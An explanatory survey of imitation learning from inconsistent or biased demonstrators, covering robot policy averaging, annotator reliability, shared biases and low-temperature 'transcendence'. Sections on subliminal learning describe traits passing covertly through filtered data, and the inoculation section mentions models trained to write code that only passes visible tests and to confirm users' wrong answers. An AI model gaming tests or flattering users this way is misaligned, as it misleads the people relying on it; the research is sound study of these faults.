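Many robot policies output a number, such as a steering angle, and training minimises the squared difference from the demonstrated number. Suppose there is an obstacle in the road, and half of the drivers steer left (−1) and half steer right (+1). If the policy outputs a, its expected loss is

L(a) = ½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)² = a² + 1

If half the drivers steer left around an obstacle (a = −1) and half steer right (a = +1), the expected squared error of an action a is a² + 1. This is lowest at a = 0, so the trained policy drives straight into the obstacle. Steering left or right, as every driver did, would double the loss from 1 to 2. In general, squared error is lowest at the mean of the demonstrated actions. If 70% of the drivers went left, the output with the lowest loss would be −0.4, which might still hit the obstacle.

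Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* that a policy which outputs a single bell curve has the same problem, because the best-fitting curve is centred on the mean. In their example, a robot arm can reach the same point with two quite different sets of joint angles. The average of the two sets may not reach that point. Here too, the model can't represent the mixture of actions its demonstrators took.

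The averaging that squared error produces is harmful when annotators choose incompatible actions, but it is useful when they differ only by random noise. Suppose every driver means to steer at 0.5, but their hands shake, so the recorded values have a standard deviation of 0.2. The mean of 100 recordings is typically within about 0.02 of what the drivers intended. A policy that copied the whole distribution would shake as much as the drivers did.

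Robots may seldom face a choice between distinct actions, however. *Generative policies*, which sample actions from a learned distribution, became popular in robotics partly because they can represent several distinct actions. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared them on 28 common benchmarks with regression policies, which output one action and minimise squared error. With the same network architecture, the generative policies were more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, which demanded high precision.

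Pan and colleagues also sampled many actions in deliberately ambiguous situations, such as one where a robot could push a T-shaped block from either side. The actions formed a single cluster each time. Replacing sampled actions with the mean of 64 samples lowered the success rate only from 97% to 95% on the block task and from 80% to 76% on a tool-hanging task. Datres and colleagues likewise found little conflict between valid actions in standard simulated benchmarks. A likely reason is that situations rarely repeat exactly. Once a driver has begun to turn left, the view already differs from that of a driver turning right. Researchers can still build tasks that expose averaging, such as the obstacle course in *VFP* (2025), which has several valid paths.

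Variation in the demonstrations may still harm performance. In one comparison, Pan and colleagues replaced human demonstrations with those of a trained policy that always acted the same way in the same situation. The success rate of regression rose from 58% to 64%, while that of the generative policies fell from 78% to 72%, narrowing the gap from 20 points to 8. Pan and colleagues emphasise the remaining gap, which inconsistency can't explain. But inconsistency may account for part of the original gap, though the new demonstrations could also have differed in other ways.

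### Robots with several teachers

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), known as the robomimic study, measured how well a robot learns from operators of different ability. Six people remotely controlled simulated robot arms, and each gave 50 demonstrations per task. Two were experienced ("better"), two adequate ("okay") and two inexperienced ("worse"). The table shows the success rates of two policies on two tasks, moving a can between bins and placing a square nut on a rod. The plain policy received only the current observation, while the other also had a memory of earlier ones.

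| Operators | Demonstrations | Can: plain / memory | Nut: plain / memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 100 | 83% / 99% | 59% / 66% |
| Okay | 100 | 72% / 95% | 27% / 45% |
| Worse | 100 | 57% / 92% | 22% / 39% |
| Better and worse | 200 | 76% / 100% | 47% / 73% |
| All six | 300 | 86% / 100% | 53% / 78% |
| One experienced operator | 200 | 95% / 100% | 79% / 84% |

Adding the worse pair's demonstrations to the better pair's doubled the data but made the plain policy less successful at both tasks. The policy with memory improved, especially on the nut task. Memory probably helped because earlier movements reveal which operator's style the policy is following, so the demonstrations conflict in fewer situations. But the operators differed in skill as well as style, so the results don't show how much of the harm came from inconsistency and how much from poor demonstrations.

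Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, deliberately spoiled 40% of the demonstrations in a simple simulated pick-and-place task and tested seven automatic metrics for finding the bad ones. In one condition, the defects were mostly small disturbances, such as shaky movements and tremors. A policy trained on 150 demonstrations from the spoiled set succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 72% for a policy trained on clean demonstrations. Bedi argues that such disturbances average out as demonstrations accumulate, but if so, 150 demonstrations were not enough. These figures come from only three runs per condition, and some results varied widely between runs.

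The best metric in this condition, a general method for detecting outliers, restored success to 71%. Another metric treated varied movement as a sign of quality and ranked almost every shaky demonstration above every clean one. Even a metric that detects defects may not improve the policy. Two metrics were fairly good at detecting a consistent error, dropping the object on the way, but filtering with one raised success from 36% to 48%, while the other raised it only to 37%.

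### A successful teacher who is hard to copy

A single demonstrator who nearly always succeeds can still act differently in situations that the learner can't tell apart. *Learning from an Imitable Teacher*, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes an entry in a competition for simulated robot manipulation. The teacher was a scripted program with full access to the simulator's state. The learner had no memory and received only a camera image, the robot's joint positions and a code for the instruction.

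The hardest task was inserting letter-shaped pegs into slots with about 4 millimetres of clearance. After seating a peg, the teacher held it still for 10 to 15 steps before opening the gripper. The learner couldn't distinguish the start of this pause from the end, and in most of the examples the teacher kept holding still, so the learner often never released the peg. One version failed all 240 trials, usually in this way.

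Another failure looked much like averaging. In ordinary demonstrations, the teacher moved straight down to grasp the peg, but when showing how to correct a mistake, it first rose to 2 centimetres above the grasp position. In 48 of its 83 failures, a policy trained on both kinds of demonstration hovered 1.5 to 2 centimetres above that position, where the downward and upward motions balanced.

The team shortened the pauses, made the corrections agree with the ordinary demonstrations and showed the learner how to recover from more of its own errors. The official score on this task rose from 0.44 to 0.82, and then to 0.88 after further changes and much more data. The team introduced several fixes together, so the gain from consistency alone is unknown. More data doesn't explain the whole improvement, because one revision raised successes in the team's own tests from 34 to 61 out of 80 with 6%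 fewer demonstrations.

Most developers have to work with the demonstrations they already have. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, treat each recorded action as the intended action plus an error. During training, their method can shift each action within a chosen radius to find a simpler policy that still stays close to the demonstrations. It suits teachers who share one intention but differ in skill. The designer has to choose a larger radius for less experienced teachers, so the method still relies on the designer's judgement of how good the teachers are.

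### Learning which annotators to trust

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate each annotator's reliability from the labels themselves. Their method works for tasks with a fixed set of possible labels, such as multiple-choice questions, and needs only a record of who gave each label. It adapts a formula from earlier work on imitation learning:

P(y | x, i) = βᵢ π(y | x) + (1 − βᵢ)/K

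P(y | x, i) is the probability that annotator i gives label y to question x, and π(y | x) is the model's probability for that label. The annotator's expertise, βᵢ, lies between 0 and 1. At βᵢ = 1 the annotator's labels follow the model's predictions, and at βᵢ = 0 they are random guesses among the K possible labels. Training adjusts the model and the expertise values together to minimise the negative logarithm of P over all recorded labels. If every βᵢ is 1, this is the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

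The effect is to change how strongly each label pulls on the model. Differentiating the loss shows that a label's pull, relative to ordinary training, is

w = βᵢ π(y | x) / [βᵢ π(y | x) + (1 − βᵢ)/K]

A label's effect on the model, as a fraction of its effect in ordinary training, equals the probability, according to the formula, that the label was not a guess. Suppose an annotator chooses an answer to which the model gives a probability of 10%, on a question with four options. The label has 78% of its ordinary effect if the annotator's expertise is 0.9, but only 4% if it is 0.1.

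Ghiasvand and colleagues tested this on five multiple-choice datasets, with one of three simulated annotators labelling each question. The table shows the average accuracy of the largest model they used, a version of Google's Flan-T5 with 780 million parameters. Training on the true answers gave 70.7%.

| How often the three annotators are right | Correct labels overall | Ordinary training | REALM |
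|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 10%, 10% | 37% | 47.1% | 64.4% |
| 90%, 50%, 10% | 50% | 55.8% | 64.4% |
| 90%, 90%, 10% | 63% | 63.9% | 67.2% |

With one good annotator and two bad ones, noisy labels lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 24 points, and REALM recovered 17 of them. On the datasets with more than two options, REALM estimated the good annotators' expertise at between 0.81 and 0.99 without access to the correct answers.

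These simulated annotators were unusually bad, though. One who is right 10% of the time on a four-option question does worse than the 25% expected from random guessing. With four options, the correct answer was still the most common label in the first pool, at 37%, compared with 21% for each wrong one. On a dataset with two options, the wrong answer made up 63% of the labels, and ordinary training produced a model that was right 26% of the time, while REALM reached 76%. Without that dataset, REALM's average advantage in the first pool falls from 17 points to 9.

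The two-option result is also surprising, because the two bad annotators mostly agreed with each other, so the labels alone would make them look more reliable than the good one. Presumably the model had already learned enough in pretraining to favour the good annotator's labels.

A majority vote, the usual way to combine annotators' labels, is impossible when each item has only one annotator. REALM can still estimate each annotator's reliability from their labels across many items. Even when each item has several labels, a vote can do harm if unreliable annotators outnumber reliable ones. On a dataset of Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had rated for toxicity, the smaller of two models reached 66.6% accuracy when trained on majority votes, 70.8% when trained on all the individual labels, and 73.1% when trained with REALM.

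Across three datasets with real crowd labels, REALM beat the best alternative by an average of 2.9 points. The gain was 4.2 points with one label per item and 1.6 with several. However, Ghiasvand and colleagues built each pool from the annotators who agreed most and least with the reference answers, so the annotators differed more than those in an ordinary crowd would. On a fourth dataset, labelled by trained raters of similar quality, REALM made almost no difference.

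None of these tests involved free text. The formula needs a short list of possible labels so that a guess has a known probability of 1/K, and written answers have no such list. REALM therefore can't yet estimate the expertise of the people who write a chatbot's demonstrations.

### When disagreement is worth keeping

REALM assumes that each question has a right answer and that annotators who give a different one are less reliable. But disagreement can also come from reasonable differences in interpretation or taste. In the running example, some readers might prefer the padded answer B to the shorter A, whereas C is wrong.

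In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) looked for legitimate variation in two datasets where four annotators labelled pairs of sentences and explained their decisions. In one dataset, the annotators judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Agreement between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.31 to 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

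The annotators differed from one another, but each was fairly consistent. Some chose "neither" more often, for instance, or wrote longer explanations. A simple classifier could identify the annotator from a single label and explanation 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Given the average of 50 examples from the same annotator, it was right 96% of the time.

Supervised fine-tuning can preserve these differences if it models each annotator separately. Chen, Hong and colleagues fine-tuned a separate version of a small language model, Qwen3 4B, for each annotator. These versions matched their annotator's label 64% of the time, compared with 47% for the original model. A single shared model, told which annotator to imitate, distinguished between annotators much less clearly. However, separate versions need hundreds of examples per annotator, and they can also reproduce an annotator's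 consistent mistakes. A method like REALM may instead assign a low expertise value to an annotator who only holds a minority view on a question with no single right answer.

In robotics, useful variation is sometimes easier to tell apart from harmful variation. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat differences in the path an operator takes as strategies worth keeping, and differences in speed along that path as noise. Removing the differences in speed while keeping the different paths improved performance by 15%, about as much as using 2.5 times the pretraining data.

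A strategy that works for the demonstrator may be a poor one for a robot to imitate. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) used only successful demonstrations. Some of these still relied on techniques that the robot couldn't repeat reliably, such as picking up a spoon by its edge. They let a trained policy attempt the task, used its successes and failures to identify the unreliable strategies, and removed the demonstrations that used them. On a simulated peg task, average success rose from 80% to 94%. They recommend this filtering only for the final stage of training, because a wider range of demonstrations may be useful in pretraining.

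## How biases that annotators share pass into the model

A *shared bias* is an error or habit that most demonstrators have in common. Collecting more demonstrations gives the model a more precise estimate of this bias rather than removing it.

Take the drivers with shaky hands, who meant to steer at 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and suppose that the van also pulls every driver 0.1 too far to the right. If a model learns the mean of n recordings, its expected squared error is

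E = b² + σ²/n = 0.01 + 0.04/n

where b is the shared bias and σ is the standard deviation of the individual errors. The error is 0.0104 with 100 recordings and 0.010004 with 10,000. The effect of the shaking disappears, but the model still steers at 0.6.

### When every annotator pads

Suppose all three annotators in the running example now pad most of their answers, perhaps because the company told them to be thorough. Each gives A (correct and clear) 20% of the time, B (correct but padded) 70% and C (confidently wrong) 10%. A model that copies them exactly has an expected quality of 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.62.

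The share of padded answers in the data is typically within about 5 percentage points of 70% with 100 demonstrations, and within about half a point with 10,000. Hiring a fourth annotator with the same habit tends to bring the share closer to 70%, just as asking the first three to write more does.

| Pooled annotators | A / B / C | Quality of exact copy | Quality of always giving the most probable answer |
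|---|---|---|---|
| Original three | 50% / 30% / 20% | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| All three pad | 20% / 70% / 10% | 0.62 | 0.60 |

A very low sampling temperature would help greatly with the original annotators, whose most common answer was also the best one. When everyone pads, the most common answer is B. Always giving B adds 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 to the expected quality by avoiding the wrong answers, but subtracts 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 by replacing the clear answers with padded ones.

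Estimating each annotator's reliability wouldn't help much either. If one concise writer joined the three who pad, a method that relies on agreement between annotators would probably rate the concise writer least reliable.

### Hiring, instructions and prolific writers

*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, and compared InstructGPT's outputs. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, about three quarters were under 35 and nearly 90% had a degree; 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American.

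Candidate annotators had to pass a screening test, and one criterion was how often they agreed with OpenAI's researchers. Selecting for agreement reduces inconsistency, but it also makes the chosen annotators more likely to share the researchers' views, including any mistaken ones.

Written instructions can bias all the annotators in a pool in the same way. OpenAI told the contractors producing InstructGPT's training data to put helpfulness to the user first when it conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. More demonstrations written under the original instructions would have reflected the same priorities.

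One person's habit can also act like a shared bias if that person writes much of the dataset. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied this in three datasets for which crowdworkers wrote sentences or questions. They fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model, to choose the correct label or answer. In one experiment, they included the writer's identity in the input for each example. In another, they tested the model on examples by five people whose work was absent from the training data and compared its accuracy with that on a random test set of the same size. They repeated this with five such groups.

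| Dataset | Writers | Share written by the top five | Accuracy without / with writer's identity | Change in accuracy on unseen writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 380 | 22% | 82.9% / 84.5% | −4.6 to +2.5 points |
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 53% | 52.2% / 56.4% | −23.3 to −12.4 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 70% | 53.6% / 55.3% | −9.5 to +6.5 points |

Giving BERT the writer's identity improved its accuracy on all three datasets, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance. BERT could also identify the most prolific writers of OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA from their text alone, so it could have used their habits without being given their identities.

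Differences in how hard each writer's questions are can't alone explain the original results. Geva and colleagues tested this by holding out one prolific writer at a time, then moving 10% to 30% of that person's examples into the training set while keeping its size constant. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the writer's remaining examples rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points. On MNLI, which is far larger and depends less on a few people, accuracy hardly changed.

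These experiments show that an ordinary test set can hide a bias. If the same people write the training and test examples, a model that has learned their habits scores higher. Geva and colleagues therefore recommend using different annotators for the test set, which exposes the habits of individuals but not a bias that the new annotators share with the old ones. The experiments don't show a model learning to write like its annotators, because the workers wrote the model's input text.

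### Biases that come from pretraining

A model can be biased even when its annotators are not. Earlier work found that fine-tuned language models often show stronger cognitive biases (systematic departures from rational judgement) than the pretrained models they came from, so the fine-tuning data seemed a likely cause. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested this by swapping the fine-tuning data.

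The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, which the models' developers had respectively used. They ran each combination three times and measured 32 biases. Each score compares a model's answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to one designed to trigger the bias. For anchoring, for example, the neutral prompt asks how much of a resource to allocate, while the other first asks whether the amount should be more than 74%.

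If the biases came from the demonstrations, models fine-tuned on the same dataset should have similar bias scores. The table gives the silhouette score for different ways of grouping the models. A silhouette score is near 0 if the groups overlap and 1 if they are perfectly separate.

| How the models are grouped | Using one score per bias | Using scores for each test scenario |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |
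| By fine-tuning dataset | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 |

Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data did. But even 0.104 is a low score, so the groups overlapped considerably. Some of the remaining variation came from chance, since the biases varied between repeated runs on identical data. Fully fine-tuned versions of two other models, Llama 2 and Mistral, showed the same pattern.

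Fine-tuning still had a large effect. One test measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Both pretrained models scored close to zero. After fine-tuning on its own dataset, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. Most of the models fine-tuned on the other's dataset had scores with the same signs, positive for T5 and negative for OLMo. Fine-tuning seems to have brought out tendencies the pretrained models already had.

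This qualifies the claim that annotators' biases explain a model's biases but doesn't contradict the padding example, in which the model copies a habit on the prompts where annotators displayed it. The loss on demonstrations doesn't determine how the model behaves on very different prompts, so its behaviour there can depend on pretraining. Pretraining also uses cross-entropy loss to imitate text, so the model may have inherited these biases from the people who wrote that text. Itzhak and colleagues didn't trace the biases to particular features of the pretraining data, and their main comparison covers only two pretrained models, which also differ in architecture.

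### Subliminal learning

When a single model writes all the demonstrations, every one of them can carry that model's biases. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) showed that removing the examples that visibly express a bias may not be enough.

In the basic experiment, a teacher model receives an instruction such as "You love owls" and then continues lists of random-looking numbers. A filter keeps only the answers that consist entirely of numbers in the right format. A student model, which starts from the same pretrained model as the teacher, trains on these lists by supervised fine-tuning. The student never receives the instruction about owls, but it often names the owl as its favourite animal.

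Cloud and colleagues gave a theoretical reason why a common starting point matters. A simplified version uses squared error. Let w be the student's initial weights and w + d the teacher's, where d is a small change that contains the teacher's bias. For a given input, let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs change with its weights. The two models' outputs then differ by about Jd, and one training step of size η moves the student's weights by

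Δw = η JᵀJd

The movement in the teacher's direction is

dᵀΔw = η‖Jd‖²

which is never negative. A small step therefore can't take the student away from the teacher, whether the input is about owls or numbers. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J and the guarantee no longer holds.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting points. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found some transfer in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The table shows how many students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than every control did, and the typical increase among those students.

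| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo models with different starting weights and pretraining data | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

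Transfer can therefore happen without a shared starting point, but it is much stronger with one when the student learns from written numbers. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it damaged the student's general language ability. When the student learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead, different models also passed on preferences, and pairs with the same starting point had no consistent advantage.

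Tang and colleagues built artificial number lists that matched the biased teacher only in how often it used each number at the start of its answers. These lists preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in three Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in four OLMo models. In Pythia, then, much of the bias was passed on through a slight preference for some numbers over others.

The effect also depends on the system prompt. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, always with Qwen's default system prompt. In one setting, the student later mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favourite animals with that prompt, but in only 13% without it. The figure before training was 9%.

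Nief and colleagues also concluded that the effect was an artefact of LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. A setting called the rank determines how many weights are added. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights, but they used the same learning rate for every rank. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each rank in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* and found the strongest transfer at the lowest ranks. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

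With 500,000 lists, the fully fine-tuned student also acquired the preference strongly. Repeating a small dataset was much less effective at passing it on. Higher-rank students trained 40 times on the same 10,000 lists still showed less of the bias than students trained twice on 25,800 different lists. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can memorise a small dataset, whereas a large one pushes it towards a simpler solution that includes the teacher's preference. More demonstrations can therefore fail to remove a shared bias, or even strengthen it.

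Most of these experiments concern harmless preferences, and not every trait transfers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a preference transfers better if it can also be produced by *steering* alone, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activations. Checking only for the teacher's own trait may miss part of the effect. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students also came to prefer animals, cities or colours similar to the teacher's favourite, and their preference for these often increased more than their preference for the favourite itself.

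### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation prompting* is one way to reduce a known bias without rewriting the demonstrations. Developers add an instruction that asks for the bias, such as "Pad your answer", to the training prompts, then leave it out when people use the model. If the model already pads when told to, the instruction makes the padded demonstrations less surprising, so training is less likely to make the model pad in general.

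Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits from ordinary training. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never used Spanish when tested without that instruction, but it still often wrote in capitals. Tan and colleagues also found early signs that the method reduces subliminal learning.

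Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested it on four more practical faults: code written only to pass a visible test, reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agreement with users' wrong answers, and abusive replies. The method reduced all four without much loss of the skills the data was meant to teach.

The agreement experiment is a clear case of shared bias. In every demonstration, a user proposed a correct answer to a maths problem, and the response praised the user and confirmed the answer. A model trained on this data also confirmed wrong answers. Telling the model during training that the user's answer was correct usually reduced this error, but the wording mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

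Wichers and colleagues found that the more strongly an instruction produced a fault before training, the better it usually worked as an inoculation, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. Developers must therefore know about the bias in advance and be able to describe it, and the model must be able to display it on request. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested three cases where the model did not reliably do this: a cipher it had never learned, hate speech it refused to write, and a pretrained model that followed instructions unreliably. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods in these tests.

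Riché and colleagues instead train a small set of added weights to produce the unwanted behaviour. They freeze these weights, attach them while the model learns the main task, and remove them afterwards. This worked in all three cases. Across nine experiments, its average trade-off between suppressing the unwanted behaviour and keeping the wanted one was also better than that of prompting, but the uncertainty was too large to say by how much.

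Inoculation can also hide the bias instead of removing it. Riché and colleagues found that prompts that shared keywords with the inoculation instruction, or even negated it, could bring the unwanted behaviour back. Similar wording only partly explains this. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) found that a prompt was more likely to revive the behaviour if it produced internal activations like those from the inoculated training prompts.

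A few unbiased demonstrations can make inoculation more reliable. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) studied six combinations of a wanted and an unwanted trait. In each, only 5% of the training examples were free of the unwanted trait. They repeated these clean examples until they made up 25% of training, gave them varied ordinary prompts, and inoculated only the rest. Compared with inoculating everything, this reduced the unwanted trait in all six cases and preserved more of the wanted trait on average. Repeating the 5% reduced the unwanted trait about as much as using enough distinct clean examples to make up 25% or 50% of training.

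The clean set has to be chosen carefully. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues put biased examples into it, the unwanted trait increased substantially, but inoculating clean examples had little effect. In the padding example, an editor could use the clear 20% of demonstrations as the clean set, but an editor who shares the annotators' taste for long answers might pick the padded ones.

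## How imitators can outperform every demonstrator

A model trained only by imitation can score higher than all of its demonstrators, which Zhang and colleagues call *transcendence*. They prove that an exact copy of the demonstrators only matches their average score. The proof doesn't apply, and transcendence is possible, when the model samples at a low temperature, when demonstrators mostly answer questions they know the answers to, or when the test prompts never occur in training.

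### Low temperature as a majority vote

At a temperature near 0, the imitator selects the most common answer, as if the demonstrators had voted. The table shows how lowering the temperature affects a copy of all three annotators and a copy of annotator 1 alone in the running example.

| Temperature | Pooled copy: A / B / C | Quality of pooled copy | Quality of copy of annotator 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
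| 1 | 50.0% / 30.0% / 20.0% | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 54.2% / 28.6% / 17.2% | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 65.8% / 23.7% / 10.5% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 86.6% / 11.2% / 2.2% | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Near 0 | 100% / 0% / 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Below a temperature of about 0.55, the pooled copy beats annotator 1, who averages 0.78. A copy of annotator 1 alone does at least as well at every temperature, so the other two annotators contributed nothing to this result. Annotator 1 already preferred A but occasionally lapsed, and a low temperature removes those lapses.

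Pooling demonstrations helps when annotators make different mistakes. Suppose two annotators each answer a question correctly 40% of the time, and the other 60% of the time each gives their own particular wrong answer. Near temperature 0, a model trained on either annotator alone almost always gives that annotator's most common answer, which is wrong. With equal amounts of data from both, the right answer makes up 40% of the training data and each wrong answer 30%, so the model is almost always right.

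Zhang and colleagues prove a general condition in their Proposition 2. The copy beats the best demonstrator at every temperature below some threshold if, and only if, always giving the copy's most probable answer would beat that demonstrator. (Their formula for temperature differs from the standard one used here, but both select the most probable answer in the limit.)

Propositions 3 and 4 describe two cases that meet the condition. In Proposition 3, a single demonstrator usually gives the best answer but sometimes picks at random. If there are ten options and the demonstrator picks at random half the time, it gives the best answer 55% of the time and each other answer 5% of the time. A copy sampled at temperature 0.5 gives the best answer 93% of the time.

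Proposition 4 concerns specialists who are always right in their own field and guess at random elsewhere. With ten specialists, ten equally common fields and ten options per question, each specialist is right 19% of the time overall. A model that exactly copies their pooled answers is also right 19% of the time, because on every question the right answer has 19% of the pooled probability and each wrong answer has 9%. Lowering the sampling temperature raises the model's accuracy to 33% at temperature 0.5 and more than 99% at 0.1. At 0.1 it does almost as well as an editor who sends every question to the right specialist, although it has no information about which specialist is which.

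Abreu and colleagues showed how large this effect can be in experiments with simulated experts. They used a network of roughly 54,500 facts about 25,000 fictional people, places and other entities. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts, a model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. Because the researchers had drawn each expert's false beliefs separately, the wrong answers to a question were scattered, and the right answer was usually the most common.

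### Learning chess from weak players

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory by training language models with 50 million parameters on text records of human chess games from the website Lichess. The models learned to predict the next character in a record and were not given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model was trained only on games by players rated below 1,000, and two others had limits of 1,300 and 1,500. Each model played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

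The models trained on players rated below 1,000 and below 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500 at a temperature of 0.001. They exceeded their training limits only at low temperatures. The third model, trained on players rated below 1,500, didn't exceed its limit.

To find where the improvement came from, the researchers took 100 games that the first model had played at temperature 0.001. In each position, they compared its move with 100 moves sampled at temperature 1, using Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning. The lower temperature raised this estimate by an average of 2.15 percentage points, from 37.8% to 40.0%, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. These results fit the idea of a vote, because weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and different players blunder in different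 ways.

The researchers attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that a player rated 1,000 may resemble a 1,500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1,500 player doesn't resemble a 2,000 player who makes them. In positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, the moves did become less varied as the rating limit rose.

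This only weakly supports the explanation. Better players would probably agree more often anyway, and frequently repeated positions come mostly from openings and endgames. There were also only three models. A ceiling of about 1,500 might instead reflect what a small network can do without seeing the board.

### Low temperature in language models

Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) compared ordinary sampling with sampling at a temperature of 0.25 on two harder tests, MATH500 (competition mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions).

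| Model | MATH500: ordinary / low temperature | GPQA Diamond: ordinary / low temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained only | 39.0% / 63.1% | 28.6% / 31.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned to follow instructions | 73.1% / 75.4% | 35.9% / 35.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, tuned to follow instructions | 38.9% / 41.7% | 29.1% / 29.4% |

The pretrained model improved by 24 points in mathematics, but the science scores barely changed. A low temperature can only help where the model already favours the right answer, and on GPQA, where random guessing would score 25%, these models often didn't. These results also don't show that the models outperformed the people who wrote their pretraining text, because nobody knows how those people would have scored.

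In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) found that low temperature produced a similar gain on MATH500, from 49.6% to 69.0%, for a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics. On a test of general helpfulness judged by another language model, low temperature raised the scores of two models but lowered that of the ordinary pretrained Qwen from 7.05 to 5.29.

The comparison with voting is also only approximate for text, because temperature acts on one token at a time. Karan and Du prove that this differs from sharpening the distribution over whole responses. Suppose that 40% of demonstrators answer a cooking question with "Use butter", 30% with "Try oil" and 30% with "Try lard", and that each word is one token. "Use butter" is the most common response, but "Try" is the more common first word. A temperature of 0.5 therefore lowers the share of "Use butter" from 40% to 31%. Squaring the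 probabilities of the whole responses and rescaling them would raise it to 47%.

Talwar and colleagues trained models to sample from such a sharpened distribution over whole responses, raising probabilities to the fourth power instead of squaring them. The instruction-tuned Qwen improved to 78.4% in mathematics and 41.0% in science, while Phi scored about the same as it had with an ordinary low temperature. The pretrained Qwen ended up giving extremely short answers. Each additional token multiplies a response's probability by at most 1, so short responses tend to be more probable whether or not they are good.

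### When people answer what they know

A copy can beat all its demonstrators even at temperature 1 if they mostly answer the questions they are good at. The mathematics and law annotators each average 0.9 in their stronger subject and 0.3 in the other, or 0.6 overall. If each writes 80% of the demonstrations in their stronger subject, the copy averages 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 in both subjects.

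Abreu and colleagues call this *skill selection* and derive a condition for two demonstrators, a and b. Let gₐ(x) be the share of demonstrations for prompt x that come from a, and Qₐ(x) the average quality of a's answers to it, with the same notation for b. Writing E for the average over test prompts, the copy's advantage over each demonstrator is

over a: E[g_b (Q_b − Qₐ)]

over b: E[gₐ (Qₐ − Q_b)]

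To beat both, the copy needs both quantities to be positive, so their sum must be positive too:

E[(Qₐ − Q_b)(gₐ − g_b)] > 0

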